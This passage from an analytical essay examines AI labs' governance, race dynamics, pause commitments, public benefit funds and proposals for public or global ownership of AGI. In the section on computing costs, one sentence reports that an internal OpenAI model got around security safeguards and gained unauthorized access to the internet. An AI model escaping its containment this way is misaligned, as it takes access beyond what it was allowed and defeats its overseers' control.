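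Weiss, in the *Arizona State Law Journal* (2026), asks whether policymakers should favor companies with "aligned" structures. The evidence so far gives little reason to reward a legal form by itself. If PBCs with trusts received tax breaks or easier access to government contracts, any company could become a PBC, create a trust and fill it with agreeable trustees. Rewarding specific powers that outsiders can check, such as the power to halt a release, would be safer. By that test, OpenAI's safety committee is stronger than Anthropic's trust, because it can stop a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to work through a board and can choose only three of its directors on their own. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business, however, since none sits on the company's board. Neither company has a body with both the committee's power to halt a release and the trustees'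 distance from the company.

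## Can one careful company matter if its rivals are ordinary?

A safety committee can halt only its own company's models. If Anthropic holds back a dangerous model and a less careful rival sells a similar one three months later, the public gains three months, and Anthropic may lose customers, staff and influence over lawmakers. If Anthropic keeps pace instead, it has to raise as much money and release models as often as its rivals, and may come to behave like them.

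### The case for taking part

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and its accounts of the risks help the public judge the whole industry. They also compete with it for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

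OpenAI similarly wrote in its Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Researchers also learn most about how the strongest models fail by working with them, and few people outside the companies that build them can do so.

The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed, and say the policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A policy document is easy to copy, so it is more impressive that some rivals also built filters to block help with biological weapons, as Anthropic had.

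### How a careful entrant can make the race worse

According to The Elysian, donors funded OpenAI to stop Google from rushing AGI to market for its shareholders' benefit. People who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, so worry about one company helped to create at least three more.

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He argues that this is a bad trade if even the best available safety is far too weak. He adds that Anthropic doesn't need to lead, since Amodei accepts that a second-place company can also set an example, though less powerfully.

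A safety mission also attracts people who might otherwise have stayed out of the race. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz recalls a widespread impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He writes that people made major life decisions because of this impression and that Anthropic did nothing to correct it. By April 2026 he considered Anthropic's Claude models "very clearly the frontier".

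The disagreement depends on how likely the careful company is to develop AGI first and how its entry affects its rivals, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that without a careful company, AGI would carry a 20% risk of disaster. A careful company enters with an even chance of getting there first, and would run only a 10% risk if it did. If its entry makes its rivals hurry and their risk rises to 30%, the overall risk is still 20%, the average of the two. If it had only a one-in-four chance of winning, its entry would increase the overall risk once its rivals' risk passed about 23%. But if it had an even chance and its rivals copied its methods, lowering their risk to 15%, the overall risk would fall to 12.5%. Nobody knows whether, in reality, a careful company does more to hurry its rivals or to make them safer.

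*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives theoretical support to both sides. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. A disaster would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AGI while spending billions to build it.

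In the same model, a careful company can help by convincing its rivals that it will move slowly. They should then slow down too, because they have less to fear from being overtaken, and all of them can end up better off (UChicago Harris (2026)).

### A model in which the careful company fails

The economist Joshua Gans reached a much bleaker conclusion in "Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?" (*Management Science*, 2025). He assumed that AGI's dangers are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will give up profit to support them. Even with these assumptions, which favor the careful company, he concluded that such a company could not control the harm.

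Gans, in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, explains the reasoning without the mathematics. A careful company competes with an ordinary one. The careful company sells only a safe product and wants as few people as possible to use unrestricted AGI, but it has to cover its costs. The ordinary company wants profit and can sell either a safe or an unrestricted product. Some customers will pay extra for an unrestricted product, and the rest don't care. The companies first race to develop AGI. The loser then decides whether to pay to develop it too, and whoever is in the market sets prices.

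Suppose there are 100 million customers, each willing to pay $20 for the safe product. The unrestricted one is worth $50 to the 20 million who are enthusiasts and $20 to everyone else. Developing AGI costs $700 million, and serving customers costs nothing.

| Who is selling | Unrestricted users | Careful company's revenue | Ordinary company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary company alone | 20 million | None | $2.6 billion |
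| The careful company alone | None | $2 billion | None |
| Both, with the safe product at $20 | 100 million | None | $1.9 billion |
| Both, with the safe product at $7 | 20 million | $560 million | $740 million |

An ordinary company with no competitor sells both versions, because it can then charge enthusiasts $50 without losing its other customers. The careful company refuses to sell the unrestricted version, so it would earn $600 million less from winning the race. Its rival can therefore afford to spend more on trying to win, and Gans predicts the rival will win.

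Even if the careful company wins, the ordinary one can still enter the market. Gans finds that the ordinary company would then sell only the unrestricted version. In the example, it charges $19, just below the price of the safe product, and takes every customer. The careful company can prevent this by cutting its price to $7, because its rival then earns more by charging the enthusiasts $37. But at $7 the careful company doesn't recover its $700 million, and 20 million people use unrestricted AGI, as many as if the careful company had never existed.

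Winning over the enthusiasts would cost far more. If the ordinary company gave its product away, the careful company would have to pay each enthusiast more than $30 to use the safe one. Since it can't tell who the enthusiasts are, it would have to pay all 100 million customers, which would cost over $3 billion. Gans calls this kind of expense prohibitive in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*. In the earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, he wrote more strongly that the careful company had "neither the incentive nor ability" to do it.

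The careful company could keep the ordinary company out by developing AGI first, if development were expensive enough. If development cost $1 billion, the ordinary company would stay out if it expected to earn only $740 million. But it would have to believe that the careful company would cut its price to $7 and lose $440 million. The careful company would also have to develop AGI before a rival with more to spend.

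### What would change the result

The careful company does badly here because some customers pay extra for an unrestricted product and nobody pays extra for a safe one. Suppose the 80 million other customers valued the safe product at $30. The ordinary company would have to charge them less than $10 to win them over, and it would earn more by selling only to enthusiasts at $50. The careful company could keep charging $20 and earn $1.6 billion, more than twice its costs, but the 20 million enthusiasts would still use unrestricted AGI.

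Businesses pay for AI they can trust, but they can reward only the safety they can see. A June 2026 essay, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, makes this point with two examples. Anthropic gained a reputation for trustworthiness from its public dispute with the Defense Department. But when SaferAI, an organization that grades AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, investors kept valuing the company more highly. They might have paid even more if the score had been better, but the example suggests that a company can weaken its less visible safeguards at little financial cost.

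A law that banned unrestricted products would remove the ordinary company's advantage, since both companies would earn the same from safe products. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors think this may be why some companies ask for regulation. Gans concludes that lasting safety probably requires a global, government-run project.

A company that is a year ahead can spend most of that year on safety and still be first. In Gans's model, though, being first doesn't keep the ordinary company out, so the lead only delays its entry. That delay would be short if the best downloadable models are only about three months behind the best closed ones.

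Gans's model leaves out most of what Amodei hopes for. A careful company in the model can't persuade rivals to adopt its methods or help lawmakers write better rules, though Gans accepts that it might make safe products a little easier for others to sell. The harm also depends only on how many customers use unrestricted AGI, so accidents inside a laboratory don't count. His result is therefore a strong objection to trying to make AGI safe by beating ordinary companies in the market, but a much weaker one to trying to change how they behave.

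### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. In its Charter, it therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

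If OpenAI had only one rival and both were careful, its promise to drop out and join a value-aligned rival would let that rival take its time. But with five competitors, some of them careless, the project OpenAI joined would still have to hurry. OpenAI also didn't say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned or estimate its chance of success, which left OpenAI room to decide that the promise didn't apply. Even if Anthropic was at the frontier in April 2026, as Mowshowitz thought, OpenAI could have said that AGI was more than two years away or that Anthropic's values were wrong.

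Altman neither repeated nor withdrew the promise in the principles he published that month. The closest passage is about working with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, since OpenAI could work with a rival for six months and then go back to competing with it. But it might apply sooner, because it doesn't require the rival to be ahead or to share OpenAI's values.

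In the same statement, Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He didn't say that the new principles replaced the Charter, so the promise to stop and assist seems to stand, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it. If rivals don't expect OpenAI to keep the promise, the promise won't make them more willing to slow down.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

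Anthropic's promise was more specific. As late as May 2025, it described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It removed that commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, are now only recommendations.

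Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic had also struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models existed by the time those studies ended. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, too.

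Anthropic did promise to respond to what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly nobody else soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
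| One competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the case that matters most for the dilemma, a careless rival close behind. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. It kept the section on competitors in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

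The old commitment was already weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They say Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, and now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in some circumstances. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. It also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

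Williams and Freund nevertheless think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments and rivals that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which a worrying report can't do. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, partly because the old promise gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold.

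Mowshowitz agrees that honesty was better, but thinks Anthropic should face consequences for breaking its word. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses passing the sirens. Habryka thinks Anthropic benefited greatly from this impression because it made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI. Mowshowitz expects that a worse competitor will become an excuse for almost any release.

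If Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are right that believable caution slows rivals, Anthropic gave up something valuable. But rivals respond only to a promise they believe, and few observers seem to have believed this one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that a prediction market on whether the policy would ever lead to a pause opened at about one in three and had fallen to about 2% by June 2026.

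### The cost of computing

Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such business, so they had to find investors. After the crisis of 2023, OpenAI's new board announced that its mission needed far more capital than donations could provide, according to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*. Most of the money goes to computing, which a company often has to commit to years ahead. If the company then pauses development, it still has to pay for that computing without revenue from the next model.

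Altman acknowledges that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks strange, and says OpenAI does it to make prosperity universal. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes his principles partly as a justification for such business decisions. Both explanations could be true, because cheap computing would help poor users as well as OpenAI's investors.

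Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first policy in 2023. In February 2026, the month it dropped the commitment to pause, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By late May it was worth $965 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify such a price, five to seven times the annual rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026. The essay argues that the company could not promise investors this growth and also promise to stop if it found something dangerous.

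The timing doesn't prove that investors caused the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). But the two explanations are closely connected, because a company needs investors to keep up with its competitors.

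Anthropic then slowed down on its own, eleven days after its shares began trading. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). No security incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models.

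At the rate of its existing contracts, Anthropic owes suppliers about $8 billion over six weeks, though it can use much of that computing for customers and other research during the delay. The delay is therefore evidence against the view that a listed company can't slow down. But it is short, and Anthropic could delay partly because it was ahead. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, and six weeks may not be enough to meet that test.

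There are some signs that the leading companies influence one another. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But Anthropic's example can't explain why OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September. That delay came before Anthropic's and followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a rival with no recent incident and a good chance of taking the lead in January also chose to wait.

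## What do today's promises of broad benefit deliver, and to whom?

Delaying a model may make people safer, but it doesn't give them any of the company's money. Frontier companies have made other promises to share money, some now worth tens of billions of dollars. The table compares the main ones by how much they offer, who receives it, when, who decides, and who could enforce the promise.

| Promise | How much | To whom | When | Who decides | Who can enforce it |
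|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares and rights worth $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Charities and researchers so far | About $1 billion approved in 2026 | The Foundation's board | Two attorneys general |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, perhaps more later | Undecided | No date | Anthropic's board | At most, Anthropic's stockholders |
| Pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees | Roughly 15% of the shares, including the company's match | Causes the donors choose | Varies | Each donor | Depends on the pledge |
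| Free and discounted AI | Worth a lot to some users and little to others | People in countries where the company offers it | Now | The company | Almost nobody |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | One share each | Children in America | 2027 | Musk | Probably nobody |

### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, though very little of its wealth is cash. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a December 2026 *New York Times* report quoted by Slashdot. By the end of that year its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, more than the net assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. The stake has probably grown since, and Not For Private Gain valued it at close to $200 billion in September.

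The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or roughly $200,000 each. That was 0.025% of its year-end assets, but it had only received its shares in October. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It therefore seems to be roughly on schedule if approved grants count as spending.

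The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programs: using AI to find better diagnostics and treatments, paying for technical work to reduce AI's risks, and supporting charities and community groups. Its announcements in September covered public health data, AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, and AI that people can use by voice. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic, thinks these areas suit the mission. It also praises two of the people hired to lead them: Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who runs the work on AI's risks, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced health grantmaker.

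The critics also worry that the Foundation might pay for things the company would have bought anyway. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their partnerships out of company funds. If the Foundation spends $20 million that OpenAI would otherwise have spent, the workers are no better off, and about three-quarters of the saving goes to OpenAI's other stockholders.

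The Foundation's stake could also shrink. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their shares. As of September, it hadn't said whether its own 5% would come from the Foundation. If it did, the Foundation would lose almost a fifth of its stock.

### Is the Foundation giving too slowly?

Not For Private Gain objects that $1 billion a year is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, to pay out about 5% a year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, but if the rule applied, it would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year from its $167 billion in assets. The critics find the slow pace especially odd because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. On that timetable, a grant that helps hospitals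 or workers prepare would do much more good now than in ten years.

The Foundation has sound reasons to sell its shares slowly. OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, so the Foundation would have to find private buyers, who might demand a discount on a very large block of shares. Selling early can also be expensive if the company keeps growing. If the shares gained 20% a year, $1 billion of stock sold today would be worth about $2.5 billion in five years.

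Giving money away too quickly can also waste it. At the average size of its 2025 grants, the Foundation would have to make about 40,000 grants a year to spend $8.4 billion. It could make much larger grants, but somebody has to check that the recipients can use the money well. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September.

Those are better reasons for taking a few years to build up than for staying below 1%. If the shares did grow by 20% a year, the Foundation could give away 5% annually and still get richer. If they fell instead, it would regret having nearly all its money in one company. It could sell some ordinary shares now without losing control of OpenAI, and keep the proceeds in safer investments until it found good uses for them.

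### A fund that Anthropic still owns

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". It gives workers whose jobs AI disrupts as an example of people the fund might help. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, but thinks bolder measures may be necessary.

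Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares that announcement with the prospectus Anthropic filed eight days later. (Token Runner discloses that it is built with Anthropic's Claude.) By the time of the prospectus, Anthropic had contributed 846,840,960 Class N shares, or 5% of its stock as of June, counting options and other rights to shares. The shares were worth about $70 billion at November's offer price of $83, and about $75 billion at $88.91, which Zinner reports as the closing price on 20 November.

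In October, Anthropic described the 5% as "subject to stockholder approval". Its prospectus reports the contribution as complete but doesn't mention a vote, and Token Runner couldn't confirm that one took place. Stockholders of a private company can often approve a decision in writing without a meeting, so they may have approved the contribution without outsiders noticing.

The fund's legal form matters more than the missing vote. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, which means Anthropic has so far given the shares to itself. For accounting purposes, the shares don't count as outstanding while the fund holds them. Until the fund sells or donates some of them, nobody outside the company gains and the other stockholders give up nothing.

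Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity so it could combine different forms of giving. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave a similar reason in 2015, when they set up an LLC for their philanthropy. A charity might find it hard, for example, to invest in a business or to send money directly to a large group of people who are not poor. But an LLC has no minimum payout, and no attorney general supervises it as a charity.

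Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board will decide what the fund pays out. The company has promised details in the coming months and said that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political donations, though Token Runner notes that the prospectus doesn't repeat this second promise. Although trustees elect most of the directors, the board might prefer to keep the shares for a bad year. If the board never paid anything out, a stockholder could try to sue it for neglecting the public benefit, but she would be asking the court to make the board give away part of a company she partly owns.

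### What happens after a fivefold rise

The fund's stake can grow with the company. Under the prospectus, Anthropic's board can add up to 2% of the stock to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The starting point is the offer price of $83, so the first two milestones are $124.50 and $186.75.

The board can add stock only if the shares have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and their average price over the ten days before the addition is also above it. The first addition therefore can't happen before the spring of 2027.

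The simple count in the table adds 2 percentage points with each addition. The last column is slightly lower because each new batch of shares also increases the total. After n additions, the fund owns 1 − 0.95/1.02ⁿ of the company, if it keeps all its shares and Anthropic issues no others.

| Share price | Multiple of the offer price | Additions allowed | Simple count | Actual stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
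| $83 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| $186.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 9% | 8.7% |
| $280.13 | 3.375 | 3 | 11% | 10.5% |
| $420.19 | 5.06 | 4 | 13% | 12.2% |

A fivefold rise would take the price to $415, just short of the fourth milestone, so the fund could own at most about 10.5%. If the milestones came every $41.50 instead of compounding, the same rise would allow eight additions, bringing the stake to 21% by a simple count. The real stake would be a little lower than the table shows, since Anthropic sold new shares in November and will probably sell more.

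At $415 a share, the fund's original stock would be worth about $351 billion, and three additions could be worth more than $400 billion. More than half of the fund's value would then depend on decisions the board doesn't have to make.

Anthropic first described the trigger as a rise in the company's value, but the prospectus uses the share price. That is harder to satisfy, because selling new shares raises a company's value without necessarily raising its share price. The stake also grows slowly compared with what OpenAI's nonprofit would have received under the abandoned profit cap if OpenAI had become extraordinarily rich. The fund would need 13 additions to exceed the OpenAI Foundation's original 26%. By then the share price would have risen about 195-fold, and Anthropic would be worth around $290 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output.

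### How 5% becomes roughly 20%

Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, but only a quarter of that was newly committed in October. The rest comes from the founders, the employees and a program under which the company matches employees' donations. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), about half of the staff take part in that program.

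Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown, but the founders have pledged 80% of their roughly 1.68 billion shares. That is about 1.34 billion shares, or 8% of the company, based on the same total share count used to calculate the fund's 5%. The employees' pledges and the match would then make up the remaining 7% or so. If the founders had already given some shares away, their part would be larger and the employees' smaller.

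The distinction matters because different people are paying. Stockholders as a whole pay for the match and for anything the fund gives away. The match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025 (a figure Token Runner found in the prospectus), or about 4% of its operating expenses. The founders and employees pay for the pledges out of their own wealth. They deserve credit for that, but Anthropic can't promise on their behalf what they will support or when.

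Whether anyone could enforce a pledge depends on how the donor made it. An employee who has already transferred shares to a charity normally can't take them back, but a founder who has only announced an intention to give can change her mind unless she has signed a binding agreement. Wealthy Americans often give through donor-advised funds, which let them take a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later, with no legal deadline for passing the money on.

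At the $1.5 trillion valuation of November's share sale, 20% is worth about $300 billion. That is more than the OpenAI Foundation has, but many separate donors will decide how to spend most of it. Some may fund work that a company's board would avoid, including criticism of Anthropic. They may also duplicate one another's grants or favor causes popular among people who work in AI.

### Free chatbots, discounts and restricted models

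Far more people have benefited from free AI than from any of these funds. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, and early in 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some users in the United States to help cover the cost. Advertising can keep a service open to people who can't afford a subscription, but it also gives the company a reason to keep users talking longer. Ads earn less from a user in Malawi than from one in California, so the company has less reason to offer the poorer user its best model. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep ads out of Claude, which leaves its paying customers and investors to cover the cost of free users.

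Discounts are narrower. Anthropic has offered Claude to 10,000 scientists around the world, with free standard accounts for their research teams or premium ones for $15 a month, for up to a year. The offer does most for laboratories that could not have afforded Claude, since those that would have bought it anyway only save money. A scientist who has built a year's work around Claude is also likely to pay for it once the discount ends. Anthropic acknowledges that its discounts for scientists and nonprofits have commercial value, which is why it runs them inside the company rather than through the fund.

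Google's best-known offers are of the same kind. In October 2025 it agreed with the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio to give eligible customers 18 months of its AI Pro subscription, which Jio valued at 35,100 rupees (about $400). At that price, ten million subscriptions would be worth $4 billion, four times what the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend in a year. But each one costs Google much less than $400 to provide, and most of the customers would probably never have paid that much. OpenAI also gave away a year of its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan in India, starting in November 2025.

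In May 2025, OpenAI also started OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers governments versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens and help with building data centers. In return, OpenAI expects them to invest in its own infrastructure. This could still be a good deal for a country, but it is closer to a sale than a gift, and the poorest countries have the least to invest.

Companies often keep their strongest models from the public, sometimes for good reason. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws so that they can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that the company extended the project in June to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Their customers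 benefit without using the model themselves. People elsewhere also benefit if they rely on the same software and receive the repairs, but a water company in a country outside the program can't use the model to check its own systems.

A government can also take access away. Anthropic says the United States issued an export control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable. But users who relied on the suspended models had no say in the decision, and most people outside the United States couldn't vote for the government that made it.

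### Americans and everyone else

Musk has promised to give one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). SpaceX now owns xAI, so the children would own a tiny part of a frontier company. The US has about 73 million children, so the gift would cost about $7.3 billion for every $100 of the share price. It would be simple and equal, and a child could keep the share for decades. But most of the world's children live in other countries and would get nothing, and the gift depends on Musk keeping his word.

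OpenAI promises to benefit all of humanity, but its foundation's early grants went mostly to American organizations. Most of the 2025 grants apparently came from its People-First AI Fund, which accepted applications only from nonprofits based in the United States. The newer programs should reach beyond the United States, especially the one for smallholder farmers, though the total of $1 billion in approved grants doesn't show how much will go abroad. But Not For Private Gain summarizes one term of OpenAI's settlement with California as requiring the Foundation to hold its charitable assets in California "for the benefit of Californians".

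Anthropic's fund has no such restriction, but "specific populations" could mean laid-off office workers in Ohio or farmers in Malawi. American politicians can regulate the company, so it is more likely to focus on American workers.

The Foundation's stake at the end of 2025 and the Anthropic fund's shares at the offer price are together worth about $237 billion. If both could sell everything at those prices and divided the money equally among 8 billion people, each person would get a one-time payment of about $30. Divided among Americans alone, it would be about $700 each. Divided among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, it would be about $300 each, or at least 100 days' income. Neither company has publicly set aside a fixed share for the people in this last group.

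## Should governments, rather than companies, make the difference?

Anthropic's board will decide whether its fund ever pays a farmer in Malawi, and the farmer can't vote for the board's members. Some people would rather have governments provide whatever special treatment AGI needs. Their proposals range from ordinary taxes to a public monopoly.

| Proposal | Who controls AGI | Who receives the income | What could go wrong |
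|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Stockholders worldwide, under one country's law | Anyone who can afford shares, and governments through taxes | People without savings bear the risk and own nothing |
| A 5% public stake | The companies, as now | Mostly private stockholders, with a little for one country's citizens | The government goes easy on companies it partly owns |
| A 50% public stake | The companies and a public commission | Half goes to one country's citizens | The same conflict of interest, only larger, and politicians choose the commission |
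| Taxation | The companies, as now | Whoever lawmakers choose | Companies avoid the tax, or a later government repeals it |
| A national project | One government | That government | It misuses AGI and nobody can stop it |
| An international project | Its member governments | Its member governments | It starts too late, or a powerful member walks out |

### A company the whole world could own

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes the proposal closest to present arrangements. It suggests keeping the ordinary corporation but spreading its shares around the world. Nick Bostrom doesn't hold this view with great conviction, and offers it partly so that people can compare it with more radical plans.

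His example is "AGI Corp", a listed American company that could be a public benefit corporation or a conventional one. People, pension funds and governments everywhere, including in rival powers, may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Ideally, charities that serve all of humanity own a significant part. The US government helps AGI Corp get far ahead, for instance by subsidizing it or restricting its competitors' access to chips, and lets it buy those competitors. In another version, several companies compete, much as they do now.

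Like Anthropic, AGI Corp could separate profits from votes. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of stock, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes a share. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI, and some of the third class could go to founders. If AGI Corp issued 989 million shares of the first class, 10 million of the second and 1 million of the third, owners of the third class would receive 0.1% of the profits and cast 48% of the votes. A few people could therefore largely control a company with owners all over the world.

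The US government could still block unsafe products or halt development until AGI Corp met government standards. To gain investors' trust, it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. AGI Corp could make that promise harder to break by putting data centers abroad. Bostrom also describes American data centers that would shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending them coded signals.

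Bostrom's main argument is that people know how property law works, whereas nobody has tried out a new institution for AGI. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign stockholders can sue in American courts. Treaties are weaker, because Congress can override one by passing a later law. Property rights have failed too, as in 1935, when the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government cancel its promises to pay certain debts in gold. But he thinks such cases are rare enough to make shares the safer choice. A company can also sell shares at once, while governments might spend years negotiating a treaty.

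Bostrom hopes foreign investors would be less inclined to race against AGI Corp or sabotage it, since they would profit from its success. This incentive would probably influence investors more than armies. When the United States suspended access to two of Anthropic's models in 2026, a foreign stockholder would have kept her shares but lost the use of the models. Bostrom accepts that rivals who fear such restrictions may continue with their own projects, and claims only that owning shares could make those projects a little less urgent.

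Anthropic's listing was a small step toward his model, since people can now buy shares without an invitation from the company. But the public owns only a small part of the stock, and the founders can outvote everyone else on general matters.

### People who can't buy shares

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. An American national project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He calculates that even if every American owned an equal share of it, its ownership would have a worldwide Gini coefficient of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. He estimates that stock ownership worldwide is slightly less unequal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

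A single score doesn't show who gains. Suppose AGI earned $8 trillion a year and people owned shares in proportion to their wealth. The richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth, so about 80 million people would get about $50,000 each. Everyone else would get about $500 on average, and those with no savings would get nothing. If the national project instead split the money equally among 340 million Americans, each would get about $23,500. A poor American would do much better with the national project, and a middle-class Brazilian would do much better with the stock market. The Malawian farmer would get nothing from either.

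Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organizations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. But a poor country's government would have to take the money from clinics and schools, and would lose it if the company failed. Taxes could help more. He also notes that if AGI made its owners astronomically rich, one slightly generous billionaire could provide for everybody, but he is wary of relying on this because people may behave differently after such a change.

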